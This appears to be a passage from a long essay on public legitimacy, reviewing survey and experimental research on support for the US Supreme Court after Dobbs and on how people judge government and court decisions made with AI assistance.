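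By 2023, people's opinions of the ruling predicted their opinions of the Court less well than in 2022, even though they reported about as much awareness of the ruling and had not changed their minds about abortion. The 2022 gap had been widest among people who saw abortion as a moral issue, but that pattern had disappeared by 2023. Gibson suggests that some people may have come to see abortion more as a political issue after months of battles in the states.

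Yet the Court's overall support had not clearly recovered. Although the fall from 45.0% to 40.7% suggests improvement, the difference between the two surveys on Gibson's full index of diffuse support could easily be due to chance. Support in 2023 remained well below its July 2020 level.

Gibson's explanation is that a ruling affects diffuse support directly for a while and then becomes part of people's general view of how the Court performs. People can later forget what upset them but keep the low opinion, so a researcher who looked only for a direct effect would wrongly conclude that support was recovering. In 2023, some direct effect remained after Gibson controlled for people's assessments of the Court's policies and their ideological distance from it, but not after he also controlled for party, ideology and social background.

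In 2023, attitudes to the rule of law were the strongest predictor of diffuse support for the Court, with a correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.29 for approval of Dobbs. This gives some hope that support might recover. However, people with little faith in the Court may also express less enthusiasm for the rule of law in surveys. Davis and Hitt found that Democrats now express a weaker abstract commitment to the rule of law than Republicans do. In their experiment on rulings that make democracy harder to practise, the effect of rule-of-law attitudes on acceptance depended on whether the ruling helped people's own side. If party loyalty also affects rule-of-law attitudes, those attitudes are a less secure basis for recovery.

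### When ratings drag loyalty down

Gibson (2024), in *The U.S. Supreme Court's Legitimacy*, found in an experiment that ratings of the Court's performance typically changed before loyalty to the institution did. Changed ratings could then undermine loyalty, but only in some circumstances, which Gibson thinks may have to be extraordinary. He accepts that Dobbs was probably such a case. This is a substantial concession from the leading defender of the view that the two kinds of support are nearly independent, but he still disagrees with Bartels and Johnston, who expect ideological disappointment to matter routinely.

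Gibson gives several reasons why Dobbs was different. The ruling concerned a moral question on which people find it hard to compromise, it took away a right that had existed for almost fifty years, and most Americans opposed it. The justices were divided and overturned a well-known precedent. News coverage was so heavy that almost everyone knew about the ruling, so the objection that people know too little about rulings to react to them does not apply.

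He also asked people how they would respond to further rulings. Among opponents of Dobbs, 64% said they would do away with the Court if it outlawed abortion in all circumstances. Among supporters of Dobbs, only 28% said they would do so if it restored abortion rights. People probably exaggerate what they would do about a hypothetical ruling that angered them. The two rulings also aren't equivalent, because a total ban would go beyond Dobbs while a reversal would only restore the earlier law. Still, the answers suggest that the Court would lose far more goodwill by ruling against people who had already lost on the issue than by ruling against people who had won.

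### Partisan sorting and chronic losers

According to Gibson, liberals won nearly half of the Court's cases before 2020, so almost everyone had some reason to remain loyal. Since then the Court's conservative majority has rarely given liberals what they want. Gibson said the problem is sustained losing, not losing by itself.

Davis and Hitt tested a version of this argument that focuses on political parties. In their account, disappointment with the Court's decisions weakens diffuse support, meaning support for the Court as an institution, only when the disappointments accumulate and fall along an existing social division. A single bad ruling rarely harms a respected institution, but repeated disappointments along such a division lead a whole group to believe that the institution treats it unfairly.

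Davis and Hitt think the United States now meets both conditions. In 1964, 1984 and 2004, some justices voted in ways people would not have expected given the party of the president who nominated them. By 2024 none did. Republican presidents had filled fifteen of the previous twenty vacancies, although their party had won the popular vote in only seven of the last fifteen presidential elections. The justices also divided strictly by party in several prominent cases, including the 2024 ruling that gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution. Davis and Hitt acknowledge that they selected these cases and that the justices still decide many others unanimously.

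Davis and Hitt combined surveys from 2012 to 2024 that used the same six statements to measure diffuse support for the U.S. Supreme Court. From 2012 to 2016, Democrats and Republicans gave the Court similar levels of support. In September 2020, Democrats' support was 11 points lower on a 100-point scale. It was another 13 points lower in May 2022, after the leak of the Dobbs draft, and fell 7 more in June. It then recovered slightly but remained low through the end of 2024. Political scientists call this partisan sorting, meaning that people's opinions of the Court increasingly line up with their party.

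The May to June fall is the most reliable of these figures, because it comes from a single study that followed the same people. Different organisations conducted the 2020 and 2022 surveys, so some of the 13-point difference might come from how they recruited and questioned people. Democrats' support was already well below Republicans' in 2020, before Dobbs, so the abortion ruling cannot have created the division.

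Republicans' diffuse support for the Supreme Court did not rise after Dobbs, although the ruling achieved one of the conservative movement's main goals. Among people whom Davis and Hitt followed from May 2022 to April 2024, roughly three-quarters of Republicans and a similar share of Democrats ended with less diffuse support than they started with, though many of the changes were small. Random variation in answers would move about as many people up as down, so the imbalance suggests a real decline. Either winning brought the Court little goodwill from Republicans, or something besides losing also lowered support, such as media coverage that presented every case as a contest between parties. This casts some doubt on the idea that a court gains more from pleasing rulings than it loses from displeasing ones.

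Davis and Hitt estimate that nearly three-quarters of the party gap in diffuse support comes through other attitudes, such as approval of the Court and the belief that justices are just politicians in robes. On this account, being a Democrat lowers diffuse support mostly by making people think worse of the Court's conduct. But the estimate assumes that these attitudes come before the loss of support. If people first stop accepting the Court's authority and then begin to call its justices politicians, some of the influence runs the other way.

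Davis and Hitt also argue that earlier researchers underestimated the link between specific and diffuse support because they measured specific support with a single question about approval. Davis and Hitt combined five questions, including approval and confidence in the Court. With other attitudes and personal characteristics held constant, people with the highest specific support scored 62 points higher on diffuse support than people with the lowest, a much stronger relationship than the small one Gibson and Nelson described. But confidence in an institution is close to trust, which Easton considered part of diffuse support, so the two scales may partly measure the same thing and make the link look stronger than it is.

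The Court's loss of goodwill has not yet endangered its existence. Davis and Hitt reviewed two decades of polling on proposals to change the Court and concluded that its remaining support is probably enough to prevent reform.

### Opinion of the Supreme Court in 2026

Recent polls mostly measure specific support. *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low* (Jones, 2026) reports that 33% of Americans approved of the Court's work in July, the lowest figure in the 26 years Gallup has asked. *Americans' thumbs-down verdict on SCOTUS* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Gallup found 34% approving and 61% disapproving in September. YouGov's *Only 31% of Americans approve of the Supreme Court* gives a similar figure.

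*Marquette Law School Poll finds approval of United States Supreme Court declines* (Conway, 2026) reports a higher approval rating, 43%, from interviews with 1,023 adults in early September. Marquette's approval and disapproval figures add up to 100%, so undecided people seem to have had to choose a side, which may explain some of the difference. Approval in its polls has also fallen, from 54% in March 2025.

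The Marquette results for each party show how specific support follows events. Approval among Republicans fell from 84% in early 2025 to 71% in September 2026, while the Court rejected President Trump's global tariffs and his policy on birthright citizenship. Those rulings did not win over Democrats, whose approval rose briefly to 31% between those dates but was 19% at both. Three-quarters of Democrats thought the Court ruled for the Trump administration often or fairly often, compared with 46% of Republicans. The two parties are describing the same Court, so Bartels and Johnston's point about perception applies here.

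Public approval of a court also depends on more than whether people like its rulings. The law professor Ilya Somin notes in *New Survey Data on Public Perceptions of the Supreme Court* (2026) that most of the US Supreme Court's recent major decisions had majority support in a Marquette poll, although the public's view of the Court was modestly negative. A general sense that the Court favours one side may outweigh agreement with its individual decisions.

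Gallup's question about trust in the judicial branch comes closer to measuring diffuse support, though it doesn't measure whether people think courts should keep their powers. *U.S. Supreme Court Begins Term With Historically Low Ratings* (Jones, 2026) describes this trust as at or near its historical low. A majority of Americans expressed at least a fair amount of trust in every Gallup survey from 1972 until September 2022, three months after Dobbs, but not in any since. Lotz reports that the share among Democrats fell from 58% in 2020 to 23% in 2026. Among independents it fell by about 20 points to 42%.

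Marquette also asked about reforms, and 89% supported an enforceable ethics code, 79% supported term limits for justices, and 53% supported adding justices to the Court. People can want justices to follow ethics rules while fully accepting their authority, and term limits would not reduce the Court's powers. Support for adding justices is a more serious sign of lost goodwill, because expansion would let elected politicians change which side controls the Court. But the Court would keep its right to decide, so majority support for expansion does not mean that most Americans have withdrawn diffuse support.

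### How repeated losses could use up goodwill

A general formula for regeneration makes it possible to compare a series of modest disappointments with one large shock. Let *D* be a group's average diffuse support on a scale from 0 to 100. Each year it changes as follows:

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + r(L - D_t) - h$$

*L* is the level support returns to if nothing disturbs it, perhaps because of what people learned about courts when they were young. The recovery rate *r* is the share of the gap between current support and *L* that closes each year, and *h* is the support lost to that year's disliked rulings. The values below use *L* = 60 and *r* = 0.2 as an illustration and are not estimates for any real court.

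Suppose the group starts at 60. In one case, it loses 10 points once, in year 0. In the other, it loses 4 points every year from year 1.

| Year | Single 10-point loss | 4-point loss every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| 3 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| 5 | 56.7 | 46.6 |
| 10 | 58.9 | 42.1 |

Support recovers about half of the single loss after three years. The annual losses reduce support less at first, but by year 3 the group that keeps losing has lower support than the group that lost once, and its support keeps falling towards 40. At 40, support is 20 points below *L*, so it recovers a fifth of that gap, or 4 points, each year, which exactly offsets the annual loss. In general, support settles at *L* − *h*/*r*. Doubling the recovery rate to 0.4 would raise this level to 50.

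In the model, the national average can also stay level while support falls among people who keep losing. Suppose one party loses 4 points a year while the other gains 4. Support settles at 40 in the first party and 80 in the second, and if the parties are the same size, the average stays at 60. Davis and Hitt's results fit a less balanced case, in which Republicans gain nothing from winning. If Republican support stayed at 60 while the other party's fell to 40, the average would fall to 50.

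Sharing the disappointments between the two parties would not raise that average. If they took turns losing 4 points, each party's support would eventually move between about 49 and 51, and the average would still be 50. But neither party's support would fall to 40, which matters if people tolerate an institution until their support drops below some threshold and then back politicians who defy it.

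Existing surveys cannot establish the value of *r*. Gibson's figures are consistent with either some recovery or none in the seven months after Dobbs. The surveys also cannot show whether *L* has stayed the same. Easton's sudden jolt might lower it permanently, for example if young Americans now learn that the Court is a partisan body. If *L* fell from 60 to 50, support would drift towards 50 even if the Court never issued another unpopular ruling. Distinguishing a lower *L* from slow recovery would require surveying the same people over many years.

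The model probably understates the effect of repeated losses, because it assumes that each one lowers support by the same amount. If goodwill softens disappointment, as court researchers believe, people with less of it should react more strongly to the next loss. Suppose the annual loss lowers support by 4 points when support is 60, and by another tenth of a point for every point that support is below 60. The group's support would then settle at 20 instead of 40, because each loss would leave less goodwill to soften the next.

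## Do government AI systems have any goodwill of their own?

Courts seem to get their goodwill from lessons people learn when young, symbols such as robes, a long record of rulings and people's attachment to democratic values. An AI system that helps an agency decide who gets a benefit would need similar sources to have goodwill of its own. Without them, people would accept its part in a decision only because they accept the agency's right to decide. In that case, AI would do little to help a distrusted agency and might reduce support for a trusted one.

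### Sources of goodwill that software lacks

Today's adults weren't taught as children about software that scores benefit claims, but they do have opinions about AI in general. König (2022), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, asked 1,115 people in Germany about six uses of AI, ranging from routine office tasks to standing for election. Only the routine tasks scored above the midpoint of the scale. The best predictor of support for AI in administration was how optimistic people were about AI outside politics. People seem to judge government software by whether they expect the technology to work, which is closer to specific support than to diffuse support.

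Software also has no courtroom, and claimants usually see its work in a letter from the agency, so any symbols they see are the agency's. In the experiment with the gavel and robes, symbols mostly reminded people of attitudes they already held. If letterheads work the same way, they would help only with people who already support the agency.

Courts have also had longer to build goodwill. An agency may replace its software every few years, and the new version may make different mistakes, so people have no single record to judge. Long national experience with digital services doesn't seem to make up for this. In *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?*, Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 17,000 people in sixteen countries in 2019 and 2020 on whether eight reasons for governments to use algorithms were acceptable. Differences between countries explained only about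 2% of the variation in answers.

The reason for using an algorithm mattered much more. Some 64% accepted algorithms as a way to reduce fraud against the government, but only 47% accepted them as a way to make decisions faster. Diffuse support should carry over from one purpose to another, but this support varied with the purpose. The survey predates ChatGPT, so the percentages may have changed, but the pattern suggests that people approved of particular benefits.

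People who hold democratic values tend to support courts, but those values add little support for government AI. König found that Germans who most wanted a democracy with competing views and room to challenge decisions were less willing to let AI decide in place of politicians. This link disappeared when he combined all six uses of AI into one scale, so it is not strong. People's ideas about democracy made almost no difference to their views on AI in administration or as an aid to political decisions. If democratic values help courts recover from shocks, a benefits agency's software lacks that source of support.

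### Trust in courts, governments and AI

American state courts have more public confidence to lend to AI systems than most institutions do. Hoodline's *State Courts Earn Top Marks in Trust Among Government Institutions* (2026) reports that 62% of registered voters had some or a great deal of confidence in them, more than in the legislative or executive branch. The November 2025 poll was conducted for the National Center for State Courts, which supports those courts. *New Poll Shows Public Trust in State Courts on the Rise* (2025) gives 63% for December 2024, so confidence barely changed. Confidence overlaps with diffuse support, but the poll question did not measure whether people think courts should keep their powers.

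Voters were much less sure about AI in the same courts. According to Court News Ohio's *State Courts Top List of Trusted Government Institutions, Poll Finds*, 51% thought it would do more harm than good, because of mistakes and reduced trust in decisions, while 31% thought it would make courts faster and more efficient. The other 18% did not know, according to 2Civility's *NCSC Survey Finds Public Trust in State Courts Remains Strong*. If the pollsters put both questions to everyone, at least 13% of voters had confidence in state courts and also expected AI to do them more harm than good, because the 62% with confidence and the 51% expecting harm add up to 113%.

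The wording combined several ideas, and a voter could expect AI to make courts both faster and less trustworthy. The task also matters. NCSC's *State of the State Courts* reports that in 2024 the public overwhelmingly supported AI tools for translating documents, simplifying legal language and improving access. These tools help people use a court without influencing who wins.

In some countries, the government may have less goodwill to pass on to its AI systems. A survey in November 2024 asked people in Britain and Japan how much they trusted their government on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 2.84 in Britain and 3.35 in Japan, both below the midpoint of 4. Agreement that AI has many beneficial applications averaged 4.29 in Britain and 4.60 in Japan. But people can accept that a technology has good uses without wanting it used on their tax returns, and agreement with "AI scares me"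 was also above the midpoint in both countries.

### Do people who trust the government accept its AI?

The survey came from the political scientists Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, who have used it in two papers. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (2026) analyses answers from 987 people in Britain and 2,157 in Japan, who rated their support for AI doing simple and complex administrative tasks from 1 to 5. It describes trust in government as a "reservoir of goodwill" that shapes how citizens interpret new administrative initiatives. *Democracy by algorithm?* (2025) examines support for AI that helps members of parliament take better decisions and for AI or robots that decide in place of politicians.

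The table shows average support and a "trust gap", the difference in support that the models predict between people who trust the government most and least. The gap is the effect of one extra point of trust multiplied by six, the distance from 1 to 7 on the trust scale. The models hold constant age, sex, education, political position, willingness to take risks and trust in other people.

| Use of AI | Britain: average support | Britain: trust gap | Japan: average support | Japan: trust gap |
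|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple administrative tasks | 2.72 | 0.8 | 3.08 | 0.5 |
| Complex administrative tasks | 2.23 | 0.6 | 2.75 | 0.5 |
| Helping MPs decide | 2.12 | 0.6 | 2.48 | 0.5 |
| Deciding in place of politicians | 1.40 | 0.1 | 2.21 | 0.3 |

People in both Britain and Japan preferred AI that assists to AI that takes over. In Britain, people who trusted the government more were also more supportive of AI, as long as officials or MPs stayed in charge. Trust made no detectable difference when AI replaced politicians. This is what we would expect if AI borrows its goodwill from institutions, since a system can hardly borrow goodwill from an institution it replaces. But nearly four in five British respondents gave the lowest possible score to AI deciding for politicians, which left very little variation for trust to explain. In Japan, where opposition was milder, some of the gap in support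 between people who trusted the government more and those who trusted it less remained when AI replaced politicians.

The gaps shrink when the researchers also hold constant what people think of AI. In Britain, the gap falls from 0.8 to 0.4 points for simple tasks and from 0.6 to 0.2 for complex ones, and the 0.2 gap could be due to chance. For simple tasks, the gap between people who agree most and least that AI is beneficial is 2.1 points, so opinions of the technology matter far more than trust in the government using it.

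The smaller figures may understate borrowing. Someone who trusts the government may come to think well of AI because the government has adopted it, and holding her opinion of AI constant would then remove part of the effect of her trust. The figures may instead overstate borrowing if some people tend to view both the government and AI favorably. A single survey cannot separate these explanations. The survey also covered plans for AI, so it shows who would let the government try the technology but not who would accept a refusal from an AI system.

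König's German survey is less encouraging for the idea of borrowing. He measured diffuse support by trust in five institutions, including the justice system and public administration, and specific support by satisfaction with how democracy works. Neither had a clear link to support for AI in administration or as an aid to political decisions. Like the smaller British figures, these results hold opinions of AI constant, so they would miss any borrowing that works through those opinions. Political support did matter for AI that replaces politicians. People who were more satisfied with democracy, and so had little reason to want their representatives replaced, were less favourable to it.

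### Can distrust of officials help AI?

Some people might welcome AI because they distrust the humans it would assist or replace. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* (Gur, Hameiri and Maaravi, 2024) surveyed 703 Jewish Israelis in April 2023, during mass protests against the government's plan to weaken the courts. It compared people on the right, whose parties were in power, with people in the centre and on the left.

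On a 100-point scale of warmth, the centre-left rated the government 12 on average, while the right rated it 49. The centre-left was warmer than the right towards AI, at 58 points against 50. On a scale from 1 to 6, the centre-left's fear that government decisions would harm them or their families averaged 4.6, while their fear of harm from AI in government averaged 2.9. On the right, the two fears were almost equal, at 3.4 and 3.3. People who fear their government may see AI as the safer option.

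But the centre-left, though much more hostile to the government, was only slightly more supportive of AI in governing, averaging 3.14 against 2.85 on the six-point scale. Both averages were below the midpoint of 3.5, so even the centre-left leaned against AI in governing. Gur and colleagues also expected the left to be more open to innovation in any circumstances, and a single survey during one crisis cannot separate that openness from distrust. Within the centre-left, people who felt less able to influence politics supported AI somewhat more, which fits the distrust explanation. But coldness towards the government did not significantly predict support for AI once the researchers accounted for other attitudes, and they had not registered their analysis in advance.

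Other evidence is mixed. Gur and colleagues cite research that found more support for AI decisions in countries with high corruption. König, however, found that people who wanted politics to carry out a single popular will were less favourable to replacing politicians with AI, and that political discontent did not explain support for AI.

The results may depend on who people imagine is controlling the system. The Israeli questions concerned AI in governing generally, so a respondent could picture something independent of the ministers she feared. A benefits claimant who distrusts an agency can't do that, because the same agency chooses the software, supplies its data and acts on its recommendations. Distrust of officials could increase support for an AI system that acts as a check on them, but probably not for one they run.

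In the United States, support for automated decisions also varies by race and by use. Sidhu and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 45% of African Americans and 25% of white respondents thought it would be fair to use algorithms for personal finance scores. For criminal risk scores, 61% of African Americans and 49% of white respondents thought it unfair. They also cite an experiment on automated red-light cameras, in which Black participants were more supportive than white ones after the researchers drew attention to the racial make-up of the local police. People who expect prejudice from an official may prefer a camera, but they may also expect a risk score to repeat the prejudice in police and court records.

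*Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* takes up the same problem for judges who set bail and pass sentence. It compares how Black, Hispanic and White Americans see judges who use AI and judges who rely on their own expertise, focusing on perceived legitimacy and procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how a decision is made. AI might reduce historical bias in judges' decisions or make it worse. The paper cites evidence that AI models covertly attach negative stereotypes to speakers of African American English, even more negative than those that earlier research recorded about African Americans. A Black defendant who distrusts the judge therefore has reason to be wary of the judge's software too. A national average could also hide opposite reactions in different groups, as it did after the Supreme Court's health care ruling.

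### What AI does to the institution that uses it

A government that introduces AI also risks its own reputation. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, analyzed this using principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when a principal gives a task to an agent whose work is hard to check. They treated the public as the principal and the AI system as the agent. They predicted "failure by success", in which early gains in efficiency would win approval and lead governments to use more AI, until people noticed how much control they had given up.

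In one study, 1,198 people in Britain read three short texts, one each about tax, welfare and bail. Some texts described human officials doing the work. Others described AI doing routine parts of it and the benefits this would bring. The rest described the same benefits and added one of three risks: the state would lose the human skills to manage without AI, people would struggle to challenge the AI's decisions, or nobody could see how the AI reached them.

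Reading about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, about a third of a standard deviation. It also raised people's sense of lost control, from an average of 4.14 with human officials to about 4.5 with AI on a scale from 1 to 7. When the text added a risk, that score rose to around 5.4 and trust fell below its level with human officials. The drop in trust was similar for all three risks, and about two-thirds or more of the people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

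The gain in trust looks mostly like specific support. The researchers measured trust by asking whether people agreed that the government always acts in citizens' best interests and that it makes quick and good decisions. A text about a more efficient service is likely to raise agreement with the second statement even if readers' loyalty hasn't changed. Every text about AI mentioned benefits, so the experiment can't separate the appeal of AI from the appeal of a better service. The questions about control, which asked whether "anonymous forces" make the decisions that affect people's lives, come closer to measuring legitimacy, but someone can feel powerless and still accept the government's right to decide.

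The researchers also did not test a matching warning about human officials, such as their prejudices or the difficulty of challenging them, so some of the fall in trust may be a reaction to reading about any serious flaw in the state. Trust in government is supposed to be fairly stable, yet here it fell after people read a text that stayed on their screen for as little as thirty seconds. For diffuse support, this immediate fall matters less than whether trust would still be lower a month later.

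AI seems to do less harm when it plays a minor part in the decision. *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* presented a nationally representative sample of 2,246 Kenyans with short invented cases in which a court had relied on legal research. In one case, a man rides his motorcycle taxi into a shopping mall to stop a violent attack, although a rule meant to protect shoppers forbids it. Participants read that either a legal researcher or a "special computer program" had done the research, then rated the legitimacy of the court's decision.

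People gave court decisions an average rating of 3.49 out of 5 when a computer program did the research and 3.51 when a human did. The researchers calculated that their data were about 25 times as likely if the source of the research made no difference as if it did. People cared more about how the court read the law, and gave higher ratings to decisions that followed a rule's purpose (3.59) than to those that followed its wording (3.40). The program lowered the rating in one of the four scenarios, about sleeping in a train station, but only by 0.12 points.

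This result is reassuring for judges who use AI for research, the most common use American federal judges report. However, the experiment measured the perceived legitimacy of single decisions, not support for courts keeping their powers. It cannot show that the court's goodwill extended to the program, because the ratings would also have matched if most people had taken little notice of a few words about a computer program. A better test would be whether the program lowers ratings only among people who already distrust the courts.

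### How settled are opinions of government AI?

People who have goodwill towards an institution should not easily change their minds about its right to decide. Opinions of government AI looked much less firm in an experiment that began in February 2023 with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers first asked how far the workers supported using algorithms instead of people for decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and approving immigrant visas. They then paid each worker to rate eight expert comments, chosen at random to be mostly favourable to AI, mostly unfavourable to AI, or about fashion. Four to seven days later, about 1,500 workers answered the questions again in what appeared to be an unrelated survey from another employer.

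Workers' views shifted towards the comments they had read. Compared with workers who had read about fashion, those who read favourable comments were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who read unfavourable comments were 8 points less likely. Even workers who were sceptical at first became more favourable after reading about AI's advantages. The average change across all the decisions was small, but it came from a few minutes of reading and lasted for days.

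Experience of an algorithm at work, by contrast, did not change opinions of government AI. The researchers told some workers that an algorithm had assigned their task and others that a member of staff had. The first group was less satisfied and put in less effort, but was no more or less willing to see governments use AI. People may not connect an employer's software with the state's. If so, agencies can't expect the public to grow fond of government AI just because people get used to AI at work.

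Opinions about using AI to punish individuals were firmer. The comments had little effect on support for AI in parole decisions or restraining orders, where support was lowest to begin with. The experiment measured support for the technology, not opinions of the agencies that might use it. Only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT at the time, and opinions may have hardened since.

Politics could harden them further. Democrats and Republicans among the workers held similar views of government AI, so neither side had a party position to defend. In the November 2024 survey in Britain, people on the right were already more favourable than people on the left. For AI that helps MPs, Pickering and colleagues' models predict a difference of about half a point out of 5 between the far left and the far right, nearly as large as the difference between people who trust the government most and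 least. If parties take sides on AI, an agency that relies on it could lose goodwill among one party's voters before the software has decided any case against them.

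## How do people react when an AI-assisted decision goes against them?

People's opinions of government AI in surveys are a poor guide to how they will react when it helps refuse their own claims, so researchers have to study people who have received unfavorable decisions. In the experiments below, the decision is unwelcome, but nobody has shown that it is wrong. The longest line of research concerns decisions by humans, and scholars disagree about why people accept the ones that go against them.

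### Does a fair procedure help people accept a loss?

The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people accept decisions by police and courts largely because they think the authorities followed a fair procedure. He calls this perceived fairness procedural justice. *Procedural justice in the courts* (2022), an evidence review by Clinks, a charity that supports voluntary groups in criminal justice, divides it into the quality of the decision-making, such as neutrality, and the quality of the treatment, such as politeness. According to the review, people are more willing to accept an outcome, even an unfavourable one, if they feel respected and have a chance to give their views. On *Common Law*, a podcast from the University of Virginia's law school, Tyler advised anyone who wants people to accept legal authority to create procedures that those people will experience as fair.

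Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988) used interviews with 652 people who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Their views of the procedure strongly influenced how satisfied they were with the outcome and what they thought of the authorities. Satisfaction with an outcome is specific support. Opinions of the authorities may include some diffuse support, but they also cover how well the police or judges did their job.

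If Tyler is right, an agency could introduce software without angering the people it refuses, as long as they still felt heard and respected. But Tyler's respondents already knew the results of the encounters they were rating. Losing may lead a defendant to conclude that the judge never listened, and so to rate the encounter as unfair.

*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson et al., 2019) varied both the procedure and the result in 28 Swedish experiments to separate their effects. In many of them, people said whether they wanted their municipality to ban religious symbols in schools. They then read whether citizens, politicians or expert administrators had made the decision, and whether the ban had gone through. In nine others, the researchers gave school classes an average of about $290, which the class either donated to Doctors Without Borders or kept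 for a celebration. Afterwards, everyone rated on seven-point scales how fair the process had been and how willing they were to "accept and comply with the decision".

The table converts the estimated effects on acceptance in four of the experiments into points on the seven-point scale.

| Participants and issue | Procedures compared | Effect of the better procedure | Effect of getting one's way |
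|---|---|---|---|
| 312 rail and bus travellers, religious symbols | Referendum or expert administrators | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 118 pupils, class money | Expert decision with or without a discussion first | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 210 pupils, class money | Class vote with or without interference by the organisers | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 1,001 Swedish adults, ban on begging | Referendum or local council | 0.1 | 2.5 |

Getting one's way increased acceptance in all 27 main experiments, while the procedure had a detectable overall effect in only seven. Procedure mattered most, relative to the outcome, when the organisers disliked the result of a class vote and openly interfered by making the class vote again. People seem to notice a rigged process, but they care much less which of several respectable processes the authorities use.

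The experiment with travellers shows why Tyler's interviews could give such a different impression. On a scale from 0 to 1, holding a referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285, and each unit of perceived fairness raised acceptance by 0.378. Adding a tiny direct effect gives the total effect of the procedure:

$$0.285 \times 0.378 - 0.011 \approx 0.097$$

Winning also made the process look fairer, by 0.196, and had a large direct effect on acceptance as well:

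$$0.196 \times 0.378 + 0.323 \approx 0.397$$

People are much more likely to accept a decision when they think it was made fairly, as Tyler found. But an authority can change perceived fairness only a little by changing its procedure, and people's sense of fairness partly reflects their satisfaction with winning. Here, people judged an identical procedure less fair when they lost. This fits poorly with the positivity theory of courts, which holds that losers think about how judges decided and find a reason to accept the result in the procedure.

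People may want a say in a decision partly to get the outcome they prefer. In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Engel describes a laboratory experiment that he published with two co-authors in 2024. Participants earned money through a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to one of ten organisations. They could pay to have the organisation chosen by vote instead of at random. The more influence the vote gave them, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid the tax. Most of them expected, correctly, that the others would vote for organisations they themselves found acceptable. Engel and his co-authors concluded that participants wanted a say mainly to send the money where they preferred, rather than for the sake of participating.

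Neither result disproves Tyler's claim. Esaiasson and colleagues studied policies that affect many people at once, and note that most research on procedural justice concerns decisions about individuals, where being heard may matter more. A refused visa is much closer to Tyler's police stops than to a referendum on begging. Esaiasson and colleagues also accept that fair procedures might build trust in an authority over the years without making anyone happier about a particular decision. This would build diffuse support, which they could not measure by asking about compliance with one decision.

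### Losing to an algorithm

If the outcome matters more than the procedure, people's reactions should depend more on the result than on whether an official or software made the decision. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested the effect of the result. Early in 2019 they told American workers on Mechanical Turk that the site was trying out an algorithm to award its Masters qualification, which opens up better-paid work. Each worker read how the site had developed the algorithm and saw a table of its error rates. In one version, the rates were nearly the same for every group, between 6.2% and 6.5%. In the other, they were 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men, and 0.7% for white workers and around 6% for Asian, Hispanic and Native American workers. The workers then submitted their IDs and were told whether they had passed,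 which the researchers had decided at random.

Among the 579 workers in the analysis, failing lowered the average fairness rating by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale, and seeing the biased error rates lowered it by 0.41. The biased algorithm would therefore get an average rating about 0.6 points higher from workers it passed than the even-handed algorithm would get from workers it failed.

Self-interest is the obvious explanation, but workers who failed may also have suspected an error. Nearly three-quarters of the workers had expected to pass, so failing gave them some reason to doubt the result, and one of the six fairness questions was about whether the process would make mistakes. But workers who had expected to fail also rated the algorithm as less fair when they did, so suspicion of an error can't fully explain the lower ratings.

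Procedure mattered little, as in most of the Swedish experiments. Wang and colleagues varied who had built the algorithm, whether it used machine learning or hand-written rules, whether the site published details about it, and whether staff reviewed its results. Together, these factors explained less than 1% of the variation in fairness ratings.

Every worker in this experiment faced an algorithm, so it cannot show whether people react worse to losing when software decides than when a person does. The decision also came from a private company. The workers rated the algorithm's fairness, which is different from either kind of support for an institution. A worker could think the algorithm unfair and still accept that the site has the right to decide who gets its qualification.

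Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, compared decisions attributed to an AI with decisions attributed to a lecturer, using real topic assignments at a German university. Over four semesters from summer 2023, students in 39 courses entered their preferred topics for presentations or projects. In some courses, the lecturer announced that an AI would assign the topics and that the lecturer had no say. In the others, lecturers said they would assign the topics themselves and took a two- or three-minute break to make this believable. The same matching program, which involved no AI, assigned the topics in every course. In about half the courses, the lecturer also told students that the process was fair.

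Average fairness ratings in the four groups fell between 3.66 and 3.79 out of 5. The researchers calculated that their data were about five times as likely if the supposed decision-maker made no difference as if it did, and the result was the same for ratings of how fair the process was. Students' ratings of fairness, trust, satisfaction and outrage were all strongly related to how favourable they found their own topic.

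If students forgave a lecturer for a bad topic more readily than an AI, the gap in fairness ratings between pleased and disappointed students would be wider in the AI courses. The data were about eleven times as likely if the gap was the same in both kinds of course as if it was different. Getting a bad topic from the supposed AI appeared to be no worse than getting one from the lecturer.

The students' losses were mild, however. Outrage averaged about 2 out of 5, and getting an unwanted seminar topic is much less serious than losing a state benefit. Esch and colleagues suggest that later studies should test whether the decision-maker matters when the outcome is very bad. They also measured favourability by asking students afterwards, so some students may have called their topic unfavourable because they disliked the process. The AI in their story decided without the lecturer, but the result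 is still relevant to AI-assisted decisions, since software that decides alone should provoke a stronger reaction than software whose suggestions an official can reject.

### Politicians, algorithms or both

People seem to care more about who decides when the decision is political. In April 2019, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked members of a German online panel to read about one of three ways to set the European Union's annual budget. EU politicians set the budget, an algorithm set it alone, or politicians passed a budget that an algorithm had suggested. All 572 respondents in the analysis saw the same chart of how the EU would divide the money, then rated the arrangement on several five-point scales. The table uses the results, published in 2020, to compare the two arrangements involving an algorithm with politicians alone.

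| What respondents rated | Algorithm alone | Politicians pass the algorithm's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' chance to influence the decision | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Fairness and appropriateness of the process | −0.35 | −0.07 (could be chance) |
| Likely success in reaching the EU's goals | −0.22 | −0.08 (could be chance) |
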